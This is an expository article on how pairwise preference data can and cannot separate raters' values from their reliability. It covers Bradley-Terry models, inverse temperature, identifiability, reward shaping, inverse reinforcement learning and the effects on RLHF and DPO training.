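# When preference data can separate what raters value from how reliably they judge

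## Preference data, rater models and what it means to identify something

Preference data are records of choices between options. A person or an AI model compares two chatbot answers, two summaries or two computer programs and picks the one that seems better. From many such picks, an analyst estimates how much each option is worth. Developers of language models use these data to teach their systems what people want. But each pick depends on both what the chooser values and how well the chooser judges.

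Suppose a rater compares two short programs for merging lists. Program A works. Program B has clear names and a comment on every step, but it returns a wrong result when a list contains the same number twice. The rater picks B. The rater may have missed the bug, or may have noticed it, thought it easy to fix, and cared more about code that colleagues can read. The record is "B over A" in both cases, but the lessons for anyone training a system on it are opposite, because a rater who missed the bug would want programs like A after a closer look.

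In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked developers to choose between a correct program and one that failed its tests. The majority vote of three developers scored 84.9% on 660 such pairs, with undecided answers counted as half right, and none of the developers reported low confidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's output is right. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and faulty ones with 49%, which is about chance, and felt similarly sure in both cases.

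Raters also differ in taste. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 3,000 pairs of working programs that differ only in matters such as commenting or readability, and 73 experts rated them. One pair consisted of a lightly and a heavily commented program for Fibonacci numbers. On a scale from 0 (light) to 5 (heavy), one expert gave the pair a 5 and two others gave it a 1. Since both programs work, the disagreement can't be due to a missed bug. Ordinary votes mix differences in taste with differences in reliability. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) points out that even where raters can run the code, their choices also depend on readability, maintainability, efficiency and the look of the interface.

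### Rewards, raters and the Bradley-Terry model

A *rater* is a person or an AI model that compares options. Researchers also say annotator, worker, judge or evaluator. The *reward* of an option is a number that represents how much it is valued. Economists call this number utility. A rater's *competence* is how closely the rater's answers follow the reward that the analyst wants to infer.

Whether a pick counts as an error depends on what the analyst means by "reward". Suppose a rater knowingly picks a readable program over one that works. That is an error if the reward is meant to measure whether programs work, but not if it is meant to capture the rater's own all-things-considered view of the code. The analyst has to choose between these meanings, because no amount of preference data can settle which one to use.

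To get from picks to rewards one needs a *rater model*, a rule that gives the probability of each answer for a given reward and competence. The usual one goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. In the *Bradley-Terry model* the probability that a rater picks option i over option j is

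P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r_i and r_j are the two rewards, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite answer, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 73% the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which equals the reward gap. The model is therefore equivalent to setting the log-odds equal to the difference in reward. This is restrictive because it implies a single ranking of all the options. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a case where no set of scores can reproduce the pattern of wins.

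Competence enters through one more factor:

P(i over j) = σ(β(r_i − r_j)).

The factor β is called the *inverse temperature*, a term from physics. With a reward gap of 1, a rater with β = 3 picks the better option 95% of the time, a rater with β = 0 picks each option half the time, and a rater with β = −1 picks the worse option 73% of the time. Since β multiplies the gap, doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every reward, so the two are hard to tell apart.

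*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models competence differently, as the probability q that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model instead of picking at random. A rater with a positive β almost never makes mistakes when the gap between the options is large enough, but a rater with q = 0.8 still picks the worse option one time in ten, however large the gap.

Comparisons became important for language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters see a prompt and two responses, and choose the response they prefer. In one of the survey's examples, two models were asked who is president of South Africa. One answered Jacob Zuma, the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater preferred Ramaphosa. Developers then build a *reward model* by taking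 a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusting it until the differences between the two responses' numbers make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

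The formula in this procedure usually has no β, so it treats every rater as equally competent, and differences between careful and careless raters end up in the rewards. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the method, lists what the single reward number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface the annotator used.

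### What unlimited data would settle

Whether one can recover the reward from such data is a question of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the concept in econometrics, starts from what one could learn with unlimited data of the kind available. A quantity is *identifiable* if, given the model, that knowledge determines it uniquely. Identification comes before estimation because, if two values of a quantity imply the same distribution of data, no estimator can be relied on to converge to the right one.

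Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds with β = 1 and, in the long run, raters pick program i over program j 73% of the time. Only one reward gap, about 1, fits that rate, so the gap is identifiable.

The rewards themselves are not identified, because rewards of 1 and 0 give the same 73% as rewards of 101 and 100. Adding the same constant to every reward is an *invariance*, a change in the unknown quantities that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Analysts handle it with a *normalisation*, a convention that picks one of the equivalent descriptions without adding any information about the programs. They can require the rewards to sum to zero, which gives 0.5 and −0.5, or set program j's reward to zero, which gives 1 and 0.

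Comparisons determine the options' values up to a single added constant only if a chain of comparisons links all the options, a condition that *ResponseRank* (2025) carries over to language models. If raters compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, adding 100 to every program's value while leaving the poems' values unchanged fits the data equally well, so the data can't determine how good a program is relative to a poem.

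A quantity can also be *partially identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would narrow it to a set of possible values but not to a single value. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives an example in which raters with no preference between two options must still choose, so they toss a fair coin. Suppose 70% of anonymous answers favour program A and 30% favour program B. From the answers alone, we can tell only that between 0 and 60% of them came from coin tosses. At 60%, the tosses would put 30% on each side, and the remaining 40% would all be real preferences for A. Any higher share would give B more than the 30% it got.

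More votes reduce sampling error but don't resolve the ambiguity. If the true share for A is 70%, a sample of 100 votes typically misses it by four or five percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the upper end of the range for coin tosses, but the range still runs from 0 to 60%. The ambiguity is greatest at an even split, which fits raters who all waver, two fixed camps of equal size, or raters who have no preference at all. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only these anonymous picks to decide between two such explanations is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

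Some questions can be answered in principle but require a lot of data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calculates how many answers it takes to tell whether one option is better than another by a given amount or worse by the same amount, when β is known. If β times the reward gap is 0.1, keeping the chance of a mistake to 5% takes at least 324 answers. At 0.01, it takes about 32,400. At β = 0, no number of answers is enough.

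An analyst can ignore some ambiguities. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity that remains "even in the infinite-data limit" is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the application. Adding 100 to every program's reward meets this condition because the best program stays the best. The two stories about the rater who picked B don't meet it, because they disagree about whether A or B is the better program.

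### Noise, bias and missing information

A single number for competence hides the fact that answers can depart from the reward in quite different ways. Xing's model helps to pull them apart. It borrows from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people ration their attention because attention is costly, and it writes the log-odds of an answer as

log-odds = η + β × (reward gap).

The reward here is the value a rater would settle on after considering everything relevant. η is the rater's default lean towards one option, regardless of its merits. β now measures how much attention the rater gives a pair, so it can differ between pairs.

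*Random noise* is the variation in a rater's answers when the same question is repeated. It averages out over many answers, so if a rater with no lean picks the better program 73% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers is practically always right. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of disagreement among annotators, separates random from systematic variation for a related reason: only systematic variation has structure that a model can learn.

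*Stable bias* pushes in the same direction every time. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, β is 1, and the rater leans towards B by 1.5 because its code is better commented. The log-odds for A are then −0.5, and A wins only 38% of the time. Asking the rater repeatedly makes things worse, because the majority of 101 answers favours B more than 99 times in 100. The model's fit may not reveal the bias either. Xing shows that when the lean comes from a fixed bonus for each option, such as a bonus for comments, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the answers exactly by including the bonus in the reward.

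*Missing information* means that the rater doesn't see something relevant, such as a bug. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. A reward gap of 0.1 with full attention (β = 1) and a gap of 10 with almost none (β = 0.01) both give a 52.5% chance that the rater picks the better option, although the second pair may contain a serious fault. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built the voting platform in *BigCodeArena* to address this problem. In their example, two models wrote code for a gallery website. Both versions looked reasonable when read, but running them showed that only one produced a working grid of images.

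These distinctions are about cause, which can't always be inferred from the pattern of answers. A rater who cannot see the bug may waver, which looks like noise. But the same rater may instead rely on the comments, having nothing else to go by, and pick B every time, which looks like bias. "Competence" covers both patterns, but a single β describes the noise well and the bias badly.

Suppose raters in the program example pick A 38% of the time. That fits a reward for A that is 1 higher than B's, with raters leaning towards B by 1.5, but it also fits a reward for B that is 0.5 higher, with no lean. Xing proves more generally that, for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of leans reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. Identifying the rewards therefore requires an added assumption or a different measurement, and which one depends on the kind of departure.

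Asking the same rater the same question twice is enough to identify noise, provided that the rater does not remember the first answer and has not changed their mind. Repetition does not reveal bias, because a biased rater can be perfectly consistent. Swapping the options exposes a bias towards a position on the screen. Mokhova and colleagues found that the language model Qwen3-8B essentially never kept its choice after such a swap. Swapping does not expose a bias towards commented programs, because the comments move with the program. To identify that bias, the analyst needs pairs whose reward gap is already known from another source.

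When a rater may be missing information, the remedy is to change what they can see. For example, a rater comparing programs A and B could run both. If they switch from B to A after seeing B fail, they had probably missed the bug. If they see B fail and still pick it, missing information doesn't explain the choice. They may value readable code that much, or they may have a weakness for tidy comments that they would disown on reflection. Running the programs does not separate these two explanations.

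## What comparisons reveal when the rater model is known

The best case for learning from preferences is when the analyst knows exactly how a rater turns rewards into answers. Even then, the answers do not fully determine the rewards, though they can reveal more about them when the rater makes mistakes than when the rater makes none.

If a rater always picks the option with the higher reward, comparisons among a set of options reveal only their ranking, however many questions the rater answers. Suppose the rater picks program A over B, B over C and A over C. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit these answers, and so do 100, 1 and 0. Any increasing transformation of the rewards, meaning any change that keeps their order, leaves the answers the same.

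Suppose a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and in the long run picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The log-odds equal the reward gaps, so A's reward is 1.0 above B's and B's is 2.0 above C's. The rewards are therefore 3, 2 and 0, up to an added constant. They can't be 100, 1 and 0, because A would then beat B almost every time. The two gaps also imply that A beats C 95% of the time, and any other rate would show that the rater doesn't follow the model.

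The noise adds information because its amount depends on the difference in reward. The rater errs often when two options are close in reward and seldom when they are far apart, so the error rate measures the gap. If the rater instead picked the worse option 10% of the time whatever the gap, the choices would reveal only the order of the options. The analyst also has to know the scale of the noise, because with β = 2 the same 88% would mean a gap of 1.0.

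Distances between values matter when a decision involves risk. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example with a safe action that brings 0 and a risky one that has equal chances of bringing a loss of 10 or a win. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. An errorless rater who compares the three outcomes ranks the win first and the loss last in both cases, so the ranking can't determine which action to take.

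With logistic noise, comparisons can separate the two cases, but this takes many comparisons when the rater is very reliable. With β = 1, the rater would choose the safe outcome over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. With β = 0.1, the rater picks the win of 11 75% of the time and the win of 9 71% of the time, and about 1,400 answers are enough to tell these apart with a 5% chance of error. If the analyst knows β, the less reliable rater is therefore more useful for measuring a large gap directly.

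### Comparing data sources with what an application needs

Skalse and colleagues generalize these observations. They treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward R to what an analyst would see with unlimited data. f(R) is a ranking for the errorless rater and a list of probabilities for the noisy one. Two rewards belong to the same group if f gives the same output for both, and the division of all possible rewards into such groups is the *invariance partition* of the source. With unlimited data, a sound learning method finds a reward in the same group as the true reward, but the data cannot determine which reward in that group is the true one.

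With the three programs, the errorless rater's partition puts all rewards that rank A above B above C in one group. The noisy rater's partition splits this group into infinitely many, one for each pair of gaps. Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g, and call f "no more ambiguous than" g, if any two rewards that give the same output under f also give the same output under g, which means that every group of f lies inside a group of g. Some sources are not comparable, because neither source's groups all lie inside the other's. Combining two such sources leaves less ambiguity than either has alone.

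An application, such as picking the best of three programs or choosing between a safe action and a risky one, is also a function of the reward. It *tolerates* a source's ambiguity if all rewards in the same group give the same output. An error-free ranking is therefore enough to pick the best program, but not to choose between the safe action and the risky one.

Processing the data therefore cannot reduce their ambiguity, but it can easily increase it. For example, an analyst who keeps only the majority vote on each pair turns the noisy rater's answers into an errorless ranking and discards the information about how far apart the options are in value.

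### Rewards spread over several steps

Raters often judge sequences of actions, such as an AI agent reading code, editing it and running the tests. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each transition. A *trajectory* is a sequence of transitions. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, where each step's weight is the previous step's weight multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

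With sequences, reward can move from one step to another without affecting the total. The classic account of this is by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In *potential shaping*, one picks any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state s, with 0 for states that end the task, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where action a leads from state s to state s′.

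Suppose an agent takes a program from "broken" to "diagnosed" to "fixed", with discount factor γ = 0.9. Diagnosing earns 0 and fixing earns 10. Let the potential of "diagnosed" be 4 and the other two potentials be 0. With shaping, diagnosing earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and fixing earns 10 − 4 = 6. The return for the whole repair is 9 both before shaping (0 + 0.9 × 10) and after (3.6 + 0.9 × 6). An agent can't exploit the new reward by diagnosing the bug and then idling, because each idle step in "diagnosed" earns −0.4, and the discounted penalties for idling forever add up to exactly 3.6. Ng, Harada and Russell show that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve them without further assumptions about the environment.

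Whether a rater's answers reveal the shaping depends on which comparisons the rater makes. If the rater compares only complete trajectories that start from "broken", the two rewards imply the same answers. If the rater compares the diagnosis alone with an idle step in "broken", then at β = 1 the first reward implies a 50% preference for the diagnosis and the second implies 97%.

Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited data of various kinds cannot determine about the reward function when the environment is fixed and the analyst knows it. In the table below, a *fragment* is any finite piece of a trajectory, and a complete trajectory begins in one of the environment's starting states. A transition is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state contains it. "Uniform shaping" is potential shaping with the same potential in every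 starting state.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of fragments, known logistic noise | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories, known logistic noise | Uniform shaping; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Errorless comparisons of fragments | In every environment, multiplication by a positive number and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
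| Errorless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least uniform shaping, multiplication by a positive number and the rewards of unreachable transitions; possibly more |
| Errorless comparisons of lotteries over complete trajectories | Uniform shaping, multiplication by a positive number and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| The policy of an optimal agent that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
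| The policy of an agent with known logistic noise | Any potential shaping; any change to the rewards of an action's possible outcomes that keeps their average |

The first row leaves so little undetermined because the rater may also compare a fragment with an empty one, whose return is zero, which determines even the added constant. The result in the third row depends on the environment because returns are sums. If a rater can compare one large repair with two small ones in a row, the choice shows whether the large one is worth more than the two together, and comparisons of longer sequences narrow the ratio of their values further. If the environment allows few such combinations, comparisons reveal little beyond the order.

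An errorless rater can also reveal the distances between rewards by choosing between lotteries. If the rater is indifferent between program B for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C, then B's reward lies two thirds of the way from C's to A's. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit this choice, but so do 30, 20 and 0. Gambles therefore give only relative distances, and noisy choices with a known β are needed to give the unit as well.

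Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is an optimal policy for the same environment. Skalse and colleagues find that every source in the table is enough for that purpose, except errorless comparisons of single trajectories or fragments. These fail in some environments for the same reason as in the gamble.

Rewards that fit behaviour equally well in one environment can disagree about the value of an action in another. Say an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal chances. An agent that values the outcomes at 10 and 0 behaves just like one that values them at 0 and 10, since the average is 5 either way. In an environment where the first outcome has a 90% chance, the action is worth 9 to the first agent and 1 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, for any average value we choose, some reward fits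 the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome and not only on the action. Raters who compare fragments avoid this particular problem because they see which outcome occurred.

### Judging the outcome or judging the decision

So far the rater has added up the rewards in each sequence. Knox and colleagues call this sum the *partial return* and point out that nearly all work on learning from such comparisons assumes that raters respond to it. They propose that people respond to *regret* instead, which measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available:

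regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].

V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The sum runs over the steps of the segment. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The log-odds of picking the first segment are the second segment's regret minus the first's.

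The partial-return and regret models can make very different predictions. In a grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the walker reaches a goal, suppose one segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. But walking away wastes two steps and requires two more to make up for them, which is a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the segment that approaches the goal. An analyst who wrongly assumed the partial-return model would infer from that 98% that the segments' total rewards differ by 4, when they are equal.

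Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers about all pairs of segments of a given length always lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise. The segments with the lowest regret are exactly the optimal ones, so the top of the ranking shows which actions are optimal in every state. The partial return model is not identifiable in three situations. The first is when raters make no errors, as in the choice between the safe and the risky action.

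The second is a task whose length depends on what the agent does. Adding 2 to the reward of every step in the grid changes each step's reward from -1 to 1, and the best policy then avoids the goal forever. Yet the change adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so the raters' answers don't change, even with noise. The first row of the table differs because Skalse and colleagues let raters compare fragments of different lengths, where the added amounts do not cancel. Showing raters clips of unequal length would therefore remove the ambiguity, if raters really do add up rewards.

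In the third situation, the analyst doesn't know the discount factor and the segments are one step long. Comparisons of single steps give no information about how much the rater cares about later steps. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use one-step segments. The distinction between the rater models matters little for two complete answers to the same prompt if the conversation ends there, because the models coincide when two segments start in the same state, involve no chance and run to the end of the task.

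Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The segments came from a delivery game with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination, a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep, and smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to better policies. This is good evidence for the game but weaker evidence for harder tasks. The regret model makes the reward easier to identify partly by assuming that raters are competent enough to recognise an optimal action, and Knox and colleagues expect this to hold less well where raters lack expertise. For example, a programmer who can't tell a faulty assertion from a correct one has no access to V* or Q*.

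### What observing more tasks can add

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour instead of from comparisons, has faced similar ambiguities from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. There are usually a great many, and they always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the analyst's choice is not based on evidence about the agent.

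More tasks can remove some of the ambiguity, but not all of it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides it into two kinds. *Representational* unidentifiability covers the all-zero reward and changes of unit or starting point, such as replacing rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An optimal agent behaves the same after such a change in every possible environment, so no experiment can detect the change and no prediction of the agent's choices depends on it. *Experimental* unidentifiability means that two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

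Amin and Singh's example of the experimental kind is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Either only x is rewarding, or another square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y has value, and the distances indicate how much. Amin and Singh also tried Ng and Russell's approach on 100 single mazes with various settings, using simulated 10 × 10 mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the estimated value of some square was off by more than 5.

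Amin and Singh show that if the experimenter can design any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. The first experiments find the best and worst states by letting the agent stay in one state or move to another, for many pairs at once. Later experiments let the agent choose between getting one of the other states for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, with the odds adjusted by repeated halving. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 experiments are enough. Few experimenters have this much control. Those who use mazes, for example, can only move walls.

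Knowing the noise level helps here, as it does with comparisons. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that chooses better actions more often, with a known noise level λ that corresponds to 1/β. An all-zero reward would make this agent choose at random, so any other behaviour rules it out. But a single environment leaves one free number for each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy gives only 30 independent probabilities, because the four in each state must sum to 1. The 10 missing numbers are the values of the states, and changing them is equivalent to potential shaping.

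Observing behaviour in a second environment usually supplies the information needed to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or with sufficiently different transition probabilities, identifies the reward up to an added constant. In the debugging example, the shaped reward of 3.6 and 6 matches the original 0 and 10 only at γ = 0.9. For a less patient agent with γ = 0.5, the full repair is worth 5 under the original reward and 6.6 under the shaped one, and the agent's choices differ accordingly. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also states the condition for identification in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. Two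 environments that barely differ may formally satisfy the condition, but small errors in the estimated behaviour then cause large errors in the inferred reward.

Observing an agent in one environment is sometimes enough to identify its rewards. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments without chance, where a noisy agent acts for a fixed number of steps and can get from any state to any other. Its behaviour identifies the reward of every action in every state, up to a constant, if the observed runs are long enough and the lengths of the possible round trips have no common divisor greater than 1. Suppose a mouse must move between two rooms at every step. Adding 5 to the reward of every action in one room and subtracting 5 in the other changes the total reward of every equally long run from the same start by the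 same amount, so the mouse's choices stay the same. If the mouse can also stay put, runs differ in how much time they spend in each room, and the shift affects its behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to build mazes in which the animal can stay where it is. The agent's actions must also influence where it goes next; otherwise, its behaviour reveals nothing about which places it values.

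More tasks, or a better-designed one, can thus remove the experimental kind of ambiguity, including potential shaping, but not the added constant. They also can't determine the unit of the reward. In the results of Cao and colleagues, the unit comes entirely from the known λ, because doubling both λ and every reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in every environment.

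## One rater whose reliability is unknown

The analyst seldom knows β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that most earlier work either left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a rule-of-thumb value. The alternative, estimating β and the rewards from the same answers, fails with a single rater.

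Suppose a rater picks program A over program B 88% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2. Under the rater model, these log-odds equal β times the reward gap, so the analyst learns only that product. A β of 1 with a gap of 2 fits, as does a β of 2 with a gap of 1. A β of −1 with a gap of −2 also fits, in which case B is the better program and the rater tends to pick the worse one. Xing shows that an answer about one pair carries information only about the product, so a million answers about that pair would determine the product precisely but leave β as uncertain as before.

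Adding more programs doesn't help either. Three programs have two independent gaps, which with β makes three unknowns, but only two independent log-odds, because the third is the sum of the other two. Each additional program adds one gap and one independent log-odds, so there is always one more unknown than there are independent log-odds.

Take again the rater who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. With β = 1, the rewards are 3, 2 and 0. With β = 0.1 they are 30, 20 and 0, and with β = −1 they are −3, −2 and 0, which makes C the best. In all three cases, B's reward lies two thirds of the way from C's to A's. In general, replacing every reward r by ar + b and β by β/a, for any nonzero a, leaves every choice probability unchanged. A theorem in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) implies that, for a single rater, no other changes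 to the rewards and β do this, provided that β isn't zero and the comparisons link all the options.

Economists know this problem from logit models, which have the same form. They usually fix the size of the noise. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes an equivalent convention that fixes the weight of one attribute and estimates the scale instead. If that attribute is price, values are measured in money. For example, if a traveller's log-odds of picking a train rise by 0.1 for each minute saved and fall by 0.5 for each extra euro, a minute is worth 20 cents to the traveller. This holds whatever β is, because β scales both effects and cancels in their ratio.

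*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on tailoring models to individual users, requires the weights in a user's reward to add up to one. If the log-odds rise by 3 per point of correctness and by 1 per point of clarity, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and β is 4. The paper also rules out negative weights. This requirement, unlike the first, adds information, because it assumes that no user wants less of either quality, which determines the sign of β.

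The same trade-off appears whenever researchers don't fix the noise in advance. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes it in games where an analyst infers players' rewards from their moves. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), each response has its own average reward and spread. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number changes no prediction, which is one reason for adding quality thresholds to the data.

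### Unit and sign

If a is positive, the change affects only the unit and keeps the options in order. If a is negative, it turns the best option into the worst.

Hosseini and colleagues deliberately allow negative β. A rater who has misread the instructions and marks the response to reject is as informative as a good rater, once the analyst knows to flip the answers. But the analyst can't tell from one rater's answers whether to flip them, because a rater who always marks the response they prefer leaves the same record as a rater with the opposite values who always marks the one they like less. Hosseini and colleagues set the scale of β by dividing every β by the largest in absolute size, which for a single rater leaves 1 or −1. They settle the sign by assuming that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones, which for a single rater means assuming that this rater is reliable.

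How safe it is to assume a positive β depends on what "reward" means. If reward is the rater's own considered view, β is negative only when the rater tends to choose against that view, which is probably rare apart from misread instructions. If reward is whether a program works, a negative β is easier to imagine. A rater who chooses tidy but broken programs over working ones more than half the time has a negative β on those pairs.

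### When the unit matters

The unit of reward doesn't matter for picking the best of several options. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) goes further and notes that a reward model used for ranking only has to get the order right. The unit also doesn't affect the choice between a safe and a risky action, since doubling every reward doubles the average reward of both actions.

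It does matter when developers train a language model with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the policy π for a given prompt maximises, in slightly different notation,

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Here y runs over the possible responses, π_ref is the reference model, and λ now stands for the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. The gain from adding probability to y is r(y) − λ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − λ per unit, so this must be the same number for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

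π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ),

where ∝ means "equal up to a common factor", which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The trained model's odds of writing response A rather than response B are therefore the reference model's odds times exp(gap/λ). Suppose the reference model writes A 10% of the time and B 90%, A is better by 1, and λ is 1. The trained model should then write A 23% of the time. If the rater has β = 2 but the analyst assumes β = 1, the inferred gap is 2 and the trained model writes A 45% of the time.

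Only the ratio r/λ affects the result, so a developer who tunes λ by looking at the trained model's responses corrects for a wrong unit without noticing. *Direct preference optimisation* trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and it merges λ and β into one coefficient. Solving the formula above for r shows that the reward gap is λ times a difference of log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), so the log-odds of the rater's choice are βλ times that difference. A coefficient of 0.1 could mean λ = 0.1 and β = 1, or λ = 0.05 and β = 2.

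Tuning can't correct a sum whose parts are in different units. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of an assistant. The first is better at code by 1 and the second is better at poems by 3, so the second is better overall by 2. The rater has β = 2 for code and β = 0.5 for poems, so the log-odds are 2 in favor of the first version on code and 1.5 in favor of the second on poems. An analyst who assumes β = 1 for both therefore prefers the first version by 0.5. Sums over raters have the same problem, because a more consistent rater gets more weight just for being consistent.

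Even a constant added to a reward can matter when rewards for different qualities are summed. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes each reward r through log σ(r), which has diminishing returns, before adding the results. Comparisons don't determine the constant for each prompt, but it affects how much an improvement counts after the transformation. An increase in reward from 1 to 3 adds 0.26, while the same increase shifted down by 3, from −2 to 0, adds 1.43.

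A wrong β also does harm when answers are few, because β determines how much weight a single answer gets. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. A is better, but the rater picks B by mistake. An analyst who assumes β = 1 still gives A a 27% chance of being better, but one who assumes β = 5 gives it less than 1%.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated the effect of assuming the wrong reliability, β, in small grid worlds, with five answers per inference and 1,000 candidate rewards. β could affect the inferred ranking only because fixing the candidates in advance also fixed the scale of the rewards. Overestimating β led to much worse policies, while underestimating it did little damage. If the rater makes no errors, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones for every assumed β. After an error, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially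 as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise analysts who can't measure β to guess low.

### Competence that varies by topic

Except for the rater of code and poems, each rater so far has had a single β for all prompts. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call a single β restrictive because the same person may judge some kinds of prompt more reliably than others.

Suppose a rater comparing accurate with inaccurate answers picks the accurate one 88% of the time on cooking and 62% of the time on tax law. The log-odds are about 2 and 0.5. If the rater's reliability, β, is 1 on both topics, accuracy matters four times as much to the rater in cooking as in tax law. If accuracy matters equally on both, β for tax law is a quarter of β for cooking. In the first case, a developer who wants to follow the rater's values should give accuracy less weight in tax answers. In the second,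 the developer should find someone who knows tax law. The analyst can still estimate the relative sizes of value differences within each topic, but can't compare them between topics.

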